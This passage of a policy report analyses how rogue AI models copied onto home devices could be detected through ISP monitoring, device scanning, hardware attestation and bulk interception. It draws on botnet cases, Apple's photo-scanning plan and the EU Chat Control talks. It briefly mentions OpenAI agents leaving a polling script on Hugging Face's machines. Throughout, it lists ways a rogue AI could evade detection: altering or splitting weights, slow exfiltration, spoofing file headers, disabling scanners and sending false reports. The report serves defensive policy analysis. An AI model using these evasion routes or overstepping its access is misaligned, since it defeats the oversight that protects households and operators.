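According to *Kimwolf v7*, an analysis by the security firm Unit 42, Kimwolf began infecting TV boxes around August 2025, about two months before XLab received its sample. It spread through residential proxies, services that rent out people's home connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. An app can turn a visitor's phone into such a proxy without the visitor knowing. Kimwolf's operators rented proxies and used them to reach other devices in the same home. Many TV boxes had shipped with a testing feature switched on that accepts commands without a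 password.

Krebs on Security reports that Benjamin Brundage, a student who had founded the security firm Synthient, found that the addresses of new Kimwolf infections matched those that one proxy company, IPIDEA, was offering for rent. Kimwolf thus depended on IPIDEA to spread, and on its own control servers for orders. Synthient counted more than 2 million infected devices, two-thirds of them TV boxes.

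QiAnXin XLab measured the botnet by taking over one of its control domains, so that infected devices reported to XLab instead. About 2.7 million IP addresses contacted XLab between 3 and 5 December, with no more than 1.83 million on any one day. XLab warns against treating either figure as a count of devices. Providers regularly give homes new addresses, so one device can be counted several times, while devices that are switched off or report to a different server are not counted at all. A household that receives an infected home's old address may also wrongly appear infected.

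Aisuru, a related botnet, was much easier to notice. Researchers identified it in August 2024, the month to which Unit 42 dates its first activity. By October 2025 it had spread to at least 700,000 devices, mainly routers and cameras, and could flood a target with nearly 30 terabits of data per second. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that floods from infected homes damaged providers' equipment and disrupted service for customers who had no infected device. Some of the largest providers began sharing lists of Aisuru's control servers. According to The Hacker News (2026), Lumen had blocked traffic to more than 550 servers linked to Aisuru or Kimwolf since early October 2025. Aisuru's operators had meanwhile begun renting out infected devices as proxies, which earns money while drawing less attention.

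A third route to discovery was advertising fraud. HUMAN Security, which fights such fraud, found BADBOX 2.0 while its operators were still testing it, because their methods resembled those of an earlier botnet, BADBOX. HUMAN Security had seen about 74,000 devices in that first botnet, which was part of a scheme that sent advertisers 9 billion fraudulent requests a day at its peak. BADBOX 2.0 grew despite this early discovery. Claremont Graduate University (2025) reproduces a timeline of the botnet that begins in 2022 and gives an estimate of more than 1 million infected devices by January 2025. Google later put the number above 10 million. The botnet still relied on a limited set of control domains, and HUMAN Security and its partners redirected several of them, which affected nearly 500,000 devices.

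Investigators can sometimes find malware without monitoring anyone's internet traffic. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Synthient examined a popular TV box and found malware from XCPE, a botnet that Google and other companies dismantled in November. The manufacturer had arranged for the malware to load when a buyer first switched the box on. Examining a box from a shop reveals nothing about any household, but it only finds infections that come with the product.

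Most of these botnets were detectable because they relied on central points, and Kimwolf's operators have since tried to remove theirs. The version that Unit 42 found on 3 February 2026 looks up its control server in a directory stored on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record copied across thousands of computers. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* points out that police therefore have no company to serve with an order. The malware reads the directory through five public services that also have legitimate users, so Unit 42 recommends watching for unusual Ethereum traffic from TV boxes and similar devices rather than blocking the services. An internet provider that sees only the home's public address can't tell whether such traffic comes from an infected box or from a resident who owns cryptocurrency.

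However, the new version also had a weakness. Several of its control servers presented the same identifying key, and Unit 42 found 22 of them by searching for that key. The operators had made a mistake that a more careful group, or a capable AI model, might avoid.

### Why small providers struggled to act

Smith (2026), in *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, asked a mailing list of network engineers in January how a small provider could stop the traffic from infected customers. An engineer at another small provider replied that coverage in the mainstream media would help most, because the provider could show it to customers who phoned about a bad connection. When the provider told these customers that their TV box was moving terabytes a day and taking up the whole connection, they answered that they had bought it from Walmart or Amazon, or suspected the provider of trying to sell them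 cable television. They refused to act because the box gave them free TV.

Blue Stream Fiber, an internet provider, was testing a Spamhaus list of control servers. It diverted traffic bound for those servers to a machine that captured the packets, instead of just discarding the traffic. An engineer then got into the router of a customer with an infected device and found the device's private address and hardware number. The hardware number led to a Chinese company the engineer had never heard of, and the provider still couldn't tell what the device was. A false alarm could lead to the same intrusion on a customer whose devices weren't infected.

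Others on the list disagreed about who was responsible. One engineer thought providers had a duty to filter what left their networks and suggested buying a service such as Lumen's, while another blamed the industry for letting customers connect unsafe devices. Somebody asked how filtering would work if the devices reached their control server through Tor, a network that hides where traffic is going, and was told to ask Lumen. The version of Kimwolf found less than three weeks later used Tor as its fallback.

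Blocking whole homes is easier but affects more people. The Blue Stream Fiber engineer reported that large mail companies had blocked some of the provider's IP addresses after bots tried to break into email accounts, and that customers phoned to complain that they could not read their mail. Riley Kilmer, co-founder of a company that tracks proxies, told Krebs on Security that filtering such traffic risked blocking real people because several customers often share an IP address.

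### Which rogue AIs the network would reveal

Network monitoring is most likely to detect a stolen frontier model while someone is copying it. A transfer of hundreds of gigabytes or more from one address would stand out even in sampled flow records, and few households ever send that much. Monitoring the laboratory's own connection is a better way to find the first copy than monitoring a million homes. Once the model is on a machine large enough to run it, it may produce little traffic, and the record of the transfer may disappear within weeks. A model that sends its weights in small parts over several months would also be harder to notice.

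Internet providers would probably notice a small open-weight model that spreads by itself only after it had reached many devices. A single download of the weights would not reveal it, but thousands of devices scanning their neighbours or contacting the same server would form a pattern. Lumen's algorithm found KadNap when it was on about 10,000 devices. If a model started on one device and doubled its number of copies every three days, it would take about 40 days to reach that size and another 20 to reach a million. Careful operators could delay discovery by not having the copies share a server.

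An agent program whose model runs elsewhere is the hardest of these to find on the network. If it takes orders from a known control server, an internet provider can catch it by checking traffic against a list of such servers. If it contacts only a commercial AI service and ordinary websites, its flow records look like those of any customer with a coding assistant. The script that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's machines asked for new commands every five seconds. That regular pattern is conspicuous, but many apps that check for messages produce one too. The AI company knows which account sent each request and can usually read it, so it can look for this kind of rogue AI without inspecting anyone's home traffic.

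## Scanning the device: antivirus, operating systems and file matching

Software on a home computer could find the weights, the program that loaded them and the commands that followed, none of which an internet provider can see. Most computers already run software that could look for these things, and much of it reports to a company.

### What devices already report

An antivirus program compares files with a list of known malware and watches running programs for suspicious behaviour. Microsoft Defender, which comes with Windows, also checks unfamiliar files by sending Microsoft a fingerprint (a short number calculated from the file's contents) and sometimes the file itself. This is on by default, but the owner can turn it off. Windows separately sends Microsoft diagnostic data, such as what hardware the machine has and whether updates worked, and home users have no setting that stops the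 basic part of it. Users agree to all this when they accept the terms during setup.

The graphics driver, through which programs use the graphics card, tracks how much of the card's memory each program is using. Anyone can see these figures in Windows' Task Manager. They would help find a language model, but no maker of consumer graphics cards has announced that it collects records of which models its customers run.

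The security software that employers install on company laptops collects much more. It typically logs every program that starts, the exact command that started it and the connections the program makes. The logs go to the employer's security team and usually to the software's maker. The employer consents on behalf of the staff, who can't switch the software off. Security teams already search such logs for AI tools that employees have installed without permission.

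Even these logs may not show whether the employee or an AI agent gave a command. An agent's tools can let it run any command on the user's computer as the user, without notifying them each time (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). A log would then record the agent's commands under the employee's name.

Phones block apps from reading each other's files, so an antivirus app can't search the whole device. Only the maker of the operating system could install a scanner that reads everything. For nearly all phones outside China, that means Apple, or Google together with the phone manufacturers.

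Many of the cheap TV boxes that made up most of Kimwolf run the free version of Android without Google's certification, so they lack the malware scanner that Google puts on certified devices. Their manufacturers may not send security updates, or may have arranged for the malware themselves, as with the XCPE boxes. A scanner distributed through Windows, iPhones and certified Android phones would mostly examine well-maintained devices and miss many of the devices that are easiest to infect.

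### Matching weights against a list

The simplest way to find a model is to compare the files on a device with a list of fingerprints. The usual fingerprint, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. The same file always gives the same result, and the chance that two different files share a result is negligible. A fast drive can read a 13-gigabyte file in about seven seconds, so a scanner could check every large file on a home computer overnight.

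Hugging Face publishes the SHA-256 fingerprints of the large files it hosts, which would make it easy to compile a list of fingerprints for popular open-weight models. Only the developer could supply the fingerprint of a secret frontier model, but sharing it would reveal nothing useful about the weights.

How much the scanner exposes depends on where the comparison takes place. If each device sends the fingerprints of all its files to a server, whoever runs the server can later compare them with any other list and learn who has a certain leaked document or banned book. If the device downloads the list of rogue AI fingerprints instead, it only needs to report matches. But a rogue AI that controls the device could then check whether its own file is on the list.

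Fingerprint matching is easy to defeat because changing a single bit of a file gives it a completely different SHA-256 fingerprint. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 is enough, as is converting the file to another format, encrypting it or splitting it among 15 TV boxes. Hobbyists do some of these things every day for ordinary reasons, so a popular model exists in dozens of versions with different fingerprints.

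Further training also changes the weights. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of models that run on people's own machines, describes how one group removed nearly all the safety training from models with up to 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Another group did much the same to Meta's Llama 2 with 100 examples and an hour on one consumer graphics card. The usual low-cost method can store its changes in a small separate file. The original weights then still match the list, so checking them doesn't show that the model now behaves differently.

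A looser fingerprint could compare the approximate values of the weights, which rounding barely affects. However, anyone can rearrange a model without changing what it does. Part of each layer computes roughly

output = B × f(A × input)

where A and B are tables of weights and f treats each number separately. Swapping two rows of A and the matching two columns of B leaves the output the same. If A has 4,096 rows, the number of possible orders has more than 13,000 digits. Zeng and colleagues proposed a fingerprint in 2023, called HuRef, that is meant to survive both rearrangement and further training. It requires a scanner that can read and interpret the weights, so it still fails if the file is encrypted and the scanner can't get at the copy in memory. It would also match the lawful variants that thousands of hobbyists have made.

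Matching is therefore most useful for a stolen frontier model that nobody has altered. For a small open-weight model it mostly finds enthusiasts.

### Recognising a model by what the device is doing

A scanner could ignore the file and look for inference instead. To produce each token, a computer normally has to read all the weights that the model uses for it from memory, which limits the speed:

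tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights in use

A graphics card running a 13-gigabyte model reads the same 13 gigabytes for every token it produces, so a card that reads 500 gigabytes per second can produce at most about 38 tokens per second. Few games or video editors read memory this repetitively, and the pattern remains even if someone renames, encrypts or rearranges the model's file on the drive.

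To detect a rogue AI from its memory and processor use, a scanner has to record both many times a minute, along with the names of the programs responsible. Those records also show when somebody in the house is awake and how long they spend on games or work. The scanner could analyse the records on the device and report only the result, but its maker would probably want some of the raw data to investigate false alarms.

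Like processor load, this pattern can't distinguish a rogue AI from a student's coding assistant. The scanner could look for other evidence, such as whether a person installed the software and whether the agent is trying to log in to the neighbours' devices. Such login attempts are a sign of an attack whatever program makes them, and existing security software already looks for them, so an AI detector would add little in that case.

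A rogue AI with administrator rights could also hide its activity, switch off the scanner or send false reports.

### Having the hardware vouch for the software

Hardware attestation tries to solve that problem by having a separate chip record what the computer runs. When the computer starts, it measures each piece of software before running it, and the chip updates a stored value:

new value = fingerprint(old value + fingerprint of the next piece of software)

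Software can add to this chain but can't erase earlier entries. To check the machine, someone sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number and the stored value with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. If the value matches that of approved software, the checker knows what the computer loaded when it started.

Windows 11 officially requires a chip of this kind, but the check normally covers only the start-up process. If a rogue AI breaks into a genuine copy of Windows after that, the start-up record won't show it. To cover models, the operating system would have to measure every weights file before a program could use it. It would also have to recognise weights in any format, which raises the same problems as file matching.

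The alternative is to allow only approved models and treat everything else as suspect. This would be harder to evade, but it would flag every hobbyist who modifies a model and everyone who writes their own inference software. Android phones already have a similar problem. Banking apps can check with Google whether a phone is running a certified, unmodified operating system, and some won't run if the owner has installed a different one, even one that is more secure.

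Attestation may collect little more than a signed statement about a device's software, possibly with a device identifier. Its main harm is to people's freedom to run the software they choose. Old computers and uncertified TV boxes can't produce the required statement, so a state would have to cut them off or accept incomplete coverage.

### How many people run AI at home

All three methods would flag people who lawfully run AI models on their own devices, so the number of these users matters. There seems to be no reliable count. Download figures include repeat downloads and downloads by company servers, and a program that works offline doesn't have to send usage data to anyone.

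In January 2026, the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama, a popular program for local models, and accepting requests from the open internet. Nearly half were set up to let a model use tools. Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it is on, so the search missed everyone who had kept that setting, and many of the computers it found were probably not in homes. The number of household users could easily be in the millions, but the 175,000 figure can't establish that.

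Agents have spread too. OpenClaw, a free agent program that people run on their own computers, received more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub soon after it became popular in early 2026. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they measure interest rather than use. OpenClaw usually relies on a model hosted by a commercial AI company, so it looks much like a rogue agent program whose model runs elsewhere.

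Some people have a language model on their device that they didn't seek out. Apple puts a model of about 3 billion parameters on recent iPhones and Macs that use its AI features, and Google's Chrome browser can download a language model to a suitable computer. A scanner that matches files could easily exclude these known models, but one that looks for inference would have to separate their activity from everything else on the device.

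People who choose a local model often want privacy. *AI Goes Off the Grid* cites hospitals that remove patients' names from radiology reports and lawyers who worry that a cloud service might keep confidential material. It also cites people who prepare activist media or coordinate political action and don't want a company or a state to log their prompts. A search for local models would therefore flag many of the people who had tried hardest to avoid being watched. If a million households ran a certain open model and a thousand others hosted a rogue copy of it, only about one in a thousand matches would be rogue, even if the scanner never misidentified a file.

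### Apple's plan to check photos

The closest precedent for such a scanner is client-side scanning for images of child sexual abuse. Apple announced such a system in August 2021, which would have checked photos on an iPhone as the owner uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service.

The phone would have calculated a fingerprint of each photo, called a NeuralHash. Unlike a SHA-256 hash, a NeuralHash was designed to stay the same when a picture is resized or compressed. The phone would then have compared the fingerprint with those of known abuse images, which Apple had encrypted so that neither the owner nor the phone's software could determine whether there was a match. Each photo would have gone to iCloud with an encrypted voucher containing the result and a small copy of the picture. Apple could have opened the vouchers for matching photos only once an account had about 30 matches.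 An Apple employee would then have looked at the small copies and, if they showed abuse, reported the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

To prevent misuse of the list, Apple also planned to include only images supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries, and it promised to refuse any government that wanted to add other material. Within two weeks of the announcement, though, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made two different pictures with the same fingerprint. A fingerprint that tolerates changes to a file makes false matches easier to produce, and a looser fingerprint for weights could have the same weakness.

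Fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, published *Bugs in Our Pockets* that October. They argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception on everybody's own devices. A phone that can search for one kind of content can search for others once someone changes the list, and the owner can't check what is on an encrypted list. Apple's promise to refuse government demands for such changes would hold only as long as no government passed a law compelling it to agree. The researchers also expected determined offenders to evade the scanner, while everyone else would have one more piece of software that criminals or spies could attack.

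That last risk exists with any program that has deep access to millions of machines. Microsoft estimated that a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The update system of a compulsory scanner would be an excellent target for a rogue AI looking for new hosts.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It explained its reasons most fully in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would give data thieves new openings, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance of other content. Its critics had made largely the same arguments two years earlier. Apple kept another feature from the same announcement, which looks for nudity in pictures that children send or receive. It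 warns the child and reports nothing to Apple.

Child-protection advocates thought Apple had given up too easily. In 2023 Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports of suspected abuse material, while Google sent more than 1.4 million. The companies offer different services, which explains some of the gap but seems unlikely to explain all of it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles fingerprints of abuse images, maintains that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026). Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at British intelligence agencies, argued in 2022 that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations. Victims' advocates regard the absence of scanning as a harm too, because each copy of an image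 that continues to circulate injures the victim again.

### The European proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission sought to make such scanning compulsory. Under the proposed regulation, which opponents call Chat Control, authorities could order services to search private messages, including those with end-to-end encryption. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read these messages, so the search would have had to happen on those devices. The European Parliament rejected this part of the proposal, and so did the member states after years of negotiation, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

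The two sides still disagreed about unencrypted messages. Parliament decided in 2023 to accept compulsory searches if they were a last resort, limited in time and approved by a judicial authority. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, left compulsory detection out of its 2025 position, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and talks between the Council, Parliament and Commission began on 9 December of that year. The Council prefers to let companies scan voluntarily, as Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo already do, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

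Voluntary scanning needs a legal exception, because EU law otherwise forbids companies to monitor private messages. In March 2026 Parliament considered extending the temporary exception then in force. Birgit Sippel, who was in charge of the file, wanted to limit it to images already identified or reported. She argued in the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* that only a proportionate law would survive in court. Parliament rejected an extension on 26 March by 311 votes to 228, and the exception lapsed after 3 April. Parliament amended a new version on 9 July, and the Council adopted it later that month. The new exception runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. WhatsApp and Signal are therefore exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends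 controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

A permanent law has proved harder to agree on. At the sixth round of talks, on 29 September, negotiators agreed on the tasks of a new EU Centre against child abuse but not on private chats. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) describes a proposal for companies to submit "search plans" setting out their scanning technology and safeguards against errors. Germany's negotiators didn't know what the term meant. Parliament also wants companies to search only for known images in the EU Centre's database, which would put one public body in charge of the list.

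By November at least nine governments wanted companies to be able to search for unknown images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online with the aim of abuse, as well as for known images, according to the anoni.net community, which cites a leaked German diplomatic cable. Matching files against a list can't find unknown images or grooming, so companies would need a classifier to judge private pictures and conversations. In the same cable, Spain supported its case by citing more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok.

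Until the end of November, it looked provisionally settled that the permanent law would also exclude encrypted messages. Reuter reported on 2 December that a new proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, would delete their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. Based on its reading of a leaked draft, the German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, though removing the prohibition would not make scanning mandatory. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's online safety is at risk unless the two sides agree "without delay", as O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise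 EU law*. The talks are due to end on 8 December, with several main questions still open. If they fail, the temporary exception will stay in force.

### How far the comparison holds

A search for AI models would be less intrusive than a search for abuse images in one important way. A list of model fingerprints contains nobody's photos or messages, and a match shows only that a particular model is on the device. This can still be revealing if the model was made for, say, medical questions or sexual role-play, but it is much less intrusive than having a stranger look at family pictures.

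Apple's system would also have reported customers to the authorities, whereas someone whose TV box hosts a rogue AI is a victim and would probably want to know. Millions of people already let antivirus software check their files against a list they have never read, because the software protects them and they can remove it. A scanner that looked for rogue AI and told only the owner would be close to ordinary antivirus software. It would be much more like Apple's plan if it were compulsory or reported to the police.

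A search for models would be worse in other respects. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime almost everywhere, so a correct match is serious evidence, but owning an open-weight model is legal. Apple's scanner would have examined only photos being uploaded to iCloud, and owners could have avoided it by not using iCloud. A rogue AI would not need to upload itself there, so a scanner would need access to the whole drive and probably to memory. A rogue AI with the owner's privileges could also switch off any scanner that the owner could.

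The strongest parallel is that the target is easy to change. A program that fingerprints every large file can find a leaked film or a dissident's video archive if somebody adds it to the list, with no new access to the device. A search for listed items can also grow into a wider one, as in the European talks, where several governments want to go from known images to unknown ones and then to conversations. A search for rogue AI would face similar pressure because lists of weights are easy to evade. Its operators could soon want a classifier for what an agent is doing, which would mean reading the commands and documents the agent works with.

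Engineers could limit the scanner to opening files in GGUF, a format many local models use. GGUF files begin with those four letters, and a scanner that opened only such files could not find an ordinary video or document. But a rogue AI could avoid the scanner by changing the first four bytes of its own file. To catch that file, the scanner would have to open all other files too, and its maker could allow this with a routine update.

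## Signals intelligence: what bulk interception could add

An intelligence agency can search for a rogue AI without installing anything on a home computer. It can copy traffic from international cables or obtain it from internet companies, then combine the results with data from other countries. The best-documented agencies are America's National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, partly because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked many of their documents in 2013.

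### From the cable to the analyst

*Investigatory Powers Bill* (Anderson, 2016) describes how GCHQ collects, filters and selects communications. David Anderson was then the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws. He and a security-cleared team read classified documents and questioned the agencies' analysts.

GCHQ first chooses which links to tap. About 100,000 links connected the global internet at the time. One transatlantic cable contained 47 of them, each with a capacity of 10 gigabits per second, or 108 terabytes a day if full. GCHQ can access only a tiny fraction of the links at any moment, and its computers discard much of the traffic on those as unlikely to be useful.

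The computers then search what is left. The simpler process compares this traffic, almost as it arrives, with a list of selectors, which are search terms such as a target's phone number or email address. It keeps the matches and discards the rest. A more complex process combines three or four weaker criteria. It runs on far fewer links but stores some traffic that matches no known target.

This usually still leaves more than analysts can read, so they open what looks most valuable and never see the vast majority. An analyst investigating a new threat may also query stored records from weeks or months earlier. GCHQ gets most of the value from metadata, which surprised the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies.

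The NSA collects communications inside the United States under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Starks's *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* (2026) reports that the law has lapsed, but that a court has authorised searches under it through March. The NSA can give a company a selector, such as an email address, and receive the associated account's communications. It can also search the internet backbone, a method that the Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining America's Ability to Collect Foreign Intelligence* calls upstream collection. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) says that officials must determine that each selector's user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence information. There were 349,823 such targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before.

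ODNI says Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, but American policy defines that term narrowly. Under the definition quoted in the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), collection is bulk when an agency acquires large quantities of data without using identifiers or search terms. British law applies the word "bulk" even to GCHQ's simpler process, because GCHQ must briefly copy everything on a link to compare it with the selectors. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, also counts this comparison step when it describes the American government as scanning nearly all international communications that cross the country's internet backbone. ODNI's and the Brennan Center's descriptions are compatible, because an uninvolved household's traffic may pass through the scanner every day without the NSA keeping any of it.

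The scanner also keeps some messages by mistake. The NSA tries to exclude messages between people who are both in the United States, and in 2011 the surveillance court examined how often it failed. According to court figures reproduced by emptywheel, a blog about national security, upstream collection had acquired about 13.25 million internet transactions in six months, of which 11.9 million contained only one message. The NSA reviewed 5,081 of the transactions that contained several messages and found purely domestic messages in 10 of them, or 0.197 percent. The court treated that as the highest likely rate for the single-message transactions, which gives up to about 23,500 purely domestic messages in half a year.

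### What would identify a rogue AI

ODNI defines a target as a person, group or foreign power that uses a selector, so a rogue AI that works for nobody doesn't qualify. It also doesn't obviously belong under any of the topics the court has approved so far, which are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drugs.

The NSA has had a similar problem with human hackers. In 2012 the Justice Department secretly allowed it to search cables in the United States for suspicious internet addresses and "cybersignatures", patterns associated with computer intrusions. Savage, Angwin and colleagues (2015), in *Hunting for Hackers, N.S.A. Secretly Expands Internet Spying at U.S. Border*, report that the NSA could search only for addresses and signatures it could tie to a foreign government. The agency complained that this left a "huge collection gap", because it often couldn't tell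 who was behind an attack. It wanted permission to search for any malicious activity, but a former senior official said the government never asked the court for it.

The address of a known control server would make a good selector for a rogue AI. It works like a provider's list of bad addresses, but can also catch traffic that the home provider never carries. If the model gets its instructions from a popular website, as the script on Hugging Face's machines did, the address would also match ordinary visitors' traffic.

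An agent program that rents inference needs accounts, and bulk interception systems were built to search for selectors such as an account's email address. If the rogue AI opened the account itself, the search would expose few other people, but if it stole the account, the agency would also collect the real owner's messages. Payments in most cryptocurrencies appear on a public blockchain, so anyone can follow them without intercepting anything.

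A distinctive protocol might also help, because software that splits a model among several homes could open each connection in a recognisable way. But hobbyists can use the same software, and encryption could hide the pattern. The National Research Council points out that broad search terms bring in many people of no intelligence interest, while a term as specific as a military code name brings in fewer. For a stolen frontier model, a similarly specific term would be a short sequence of bytes from its weights. A 32-byte sequence would almost never occur elsewhere by chance, and the developer could share it without giving away anything useful. But it would match only an unaltered copy sent unencrypted over a monitored link, and common file-transfer tools encrypt by default.

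GCHQ would have almost no identifiers to list for a small open-weight model that copies itself, reports to nobody and keeps changing addresses. It could use complex queries to look for long-lasting connections between homes, but this would carry the same risk of false alarms as a provider's search.

Even a precise search can collect a lot about victims. Monitoring the data that flows to a hacker means copying whatever the hacker steals. According to an internal NSA document reported by Savage and colleagues, hacker signatures "pull in a lot". If a rogue AI were copying a family's files to a server abroad, the NSA could end up with the files too. An NSA lawyer suggested keeping data stolen by hackers out of the main repository, so that analysts working on other matters couldn't search it. It is unclear whether the agency did so.

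### Following the contacts of one seized device

Suppose police seize an infected TV box, and an agency lists every internet address the box exchanged data with in the past month. After removing companies' servers, the agency has the addresses of 60 homes. Ten of those homes also host copies of the model, while the other 50 only shared files with the box. The agency then searches its stored records for all 60 homes' contacts, and does the same for each of those contacts.

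To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every home leads to 60 new ones. An infected home leads to ten infected homes and 50 clean ones, and a clean home leads only to clean ones. The numbers are invented, but they show how the list grows:

| Step | Homes added | Infected | Uninvolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts of the seized box | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Contacts of those homes | 3,600 | 100 | 3,500 |
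| Contacts of the 3,600 | 216,000 | 1,000 | 215,000 |

The infected share falls from one in six to one in 36, and then to one in 216. Real contact lists overlap, which would make the totals smaller, but shared addresses would make them larger. If 20 of the first 60 addresses each served 30 households, the first list would cover 640 households instead of 60, unless the agency and the providers could match exact times and port numbers.

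The agency could limit the growth of its lists by following only contacts whose traffic looks like the model's. If this filter kept nine in ten infected homes and one in ten clean ones, the first list would shrink to 14 homes and the second to 156, of which 75 would be uninvolved. The second list would miss 19 of the 100 infected homes. This search is far better, but it still depends on past records of the 14 homes. The agency can't know in advance which homes it will need records for, so somebody must already have been storing the records of many others.

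In the first half of 2021, while investigating a Russian threat to American critical infrastructure, the FBI ran a search that started from a list of possible victims. It checked them against its Section 702 data to find out whom the hackers were targeting. That case produced about 1.9 million queries, more than half of the year's searches likely to identify an American, according to The Record's *Russia cyber case prompted big portion of FBI's surveillance database searches*. The Justice Department found that the queries complied with the law.

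The figure counts queries, not people, and Senator Ron Wyden called the FBI's numbers "either highly alarming or entirely meaningless". Congress has since tightened the rules, and the FBI now counts each search term only once. ODNI reports 7,413 terms concerning Americans for the year to November 2025. An estimated 786 of these were used mainly to protect the person searched for. The FBI would presumably classify a search for a household with an infected TV box the same way.

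Victims' names can also spread beyond the agency that collected them. The NSA usually replaces an American's name in its reports with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", and other agencies can ask for the name. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities this way in 2025, up from 12,873 in 2024. ODNI attributes the rise to one report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. The count includes companies, so it doesn't show how many individuals were affected.

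### What the agencies can see that providers can't

The main advantage of bulk interception is that it can cover traffic from several countries. If infected devices in several countries contact a server in another, each internet provider sees only a few customers connecting to an unfamiliar address. An agency that taps the right cable, or receives data from an allied agency, can link those connections. It may also be able to hack the server. GCHQ expects this kind of hacking to become more important as encryption spreads, because it can obtain information that interception no longer can.

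The data on a single server can reveal more than months of intercepted traffic. In September 2024 the FBI, the NSA and allied agencies linked a botnet of about 260,000 routers, cameras and other devices to a Chinese company. One of the botnet's management servers held a database with more than 1.2 million records of devices that the botnet controlled or had once controlled. If operators keep such a list, investigators don't need to infer from a chain of contacts which devices are infected, but a rogue AI might have no reason to keep one.

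Like an internet provider, an agency that taps cables can't see traffic inside the home and normally can't read encrypted content. It may see even less than the provider when infected homes are in the same country, since their traffic may never reach an international link. Britain's bulk interception power is also meant for communications with people overseas. A chain of boxes in Leeds and Sheffield would be a poor target for GCHQ, so the agency could add little there, although the homes' internet providers could see every connection between them.

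### The public record against malware

GCHQ told Anderson that 95 percent of the cyber-attacks on Britain that the intelligence agencies detected in the first half of 2016 were discovered only through bulk data. This is strong evidence that the agencies depend on interception to detect cyber-attacks. The figure doesn't show what share of all attacks they find, because it excludes attacks that only companies detected and attacks that nobody detected.

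In one of Anderson's case studies, banks had identified sophisticated malware run by a criminal gang overseas. GCHQ searched its bulk data for traces of the malware, found it on a nationally important computer network, and identified the servers that controlled it. Police later arrested members of the gang. In another case, GCHQ linked a destructive attack on a European media company to other break-ins, and a British media company then learned that the same attackers had got into its network. Both cases began with a known attack, so they are better evidence that bulk data could help trace a rogue AI somebody has already found than that it could help discover one.

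GCHQ argued that, without bulk interception, protecting the media companies would have required sensors on the computers of thousands of potential victims. Detecting rogue AI involves the same choice between intercepting traffic and monitoring devices. Someone who objects to scanning private devices might prefer a search of traffic that never opens a file, even though it covers more people.

The closest public precedent for a network of infected computers without an obvious centre is Snake, a spying tool that Russia's security service used for nearly 20 years. Infected computers in more than 50 countries passed stolen data to one another in disguised traffic. The FBI learned to decode this traffic by analysing the malware and the network, and in May 2023 it used a tool of its own to make copies of Snake disable themselves. Mistakes by Snake's developers, including a badly chosen encryption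 setting, helped investigators. American investigators had worked on Snake and related tools for almost two decades, a pace that would be too slow for a model that might double its copies every three days. The public account also doesn't show how much intercepted traffic contributed.

Anderson concluded that bulk interception was vital to GCHQ and that no alternative could replace it, though encryption was slowly making it less useful outside cyber-defence. Liberty (2021), a British civil liberties organisation, objects that Anderson's review made an operational case for the powers without testing whether they were necessary. Liberty adds that requiring security clearance largely limited the choice of reviewers to people with ties to the state.

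Secrecy makes this disagreement hard to settle. Liberty had argued that in one terrorism case GCHQ could have found an unknown email account by following the contacts of known suspects. Anderson rejected this because the extremists had used several means of communication. He may well have been right, but the government's published summary left out that detail, so Liberty could not have known about it.

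Neither government has published a false positive rate for these searches, and GCHQ may not have one. Anderson found that the British agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed, apparently because its value seemed obvious to them. The official overseer recorded 60 interception errors in 2014, but that count covers mistakes such as collecting too much or intercepting the wrong address, not correct searches that led an analyst to an innocent person. Without the number of searches, matches and wrong leads, nobody outside the agencies can calculate how many households a search for rogue AI would wrongly flag. No agency appears to have said publicly whether it looked for a copy of OpenAI's model after July 2026.

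## False alarms and missed copies

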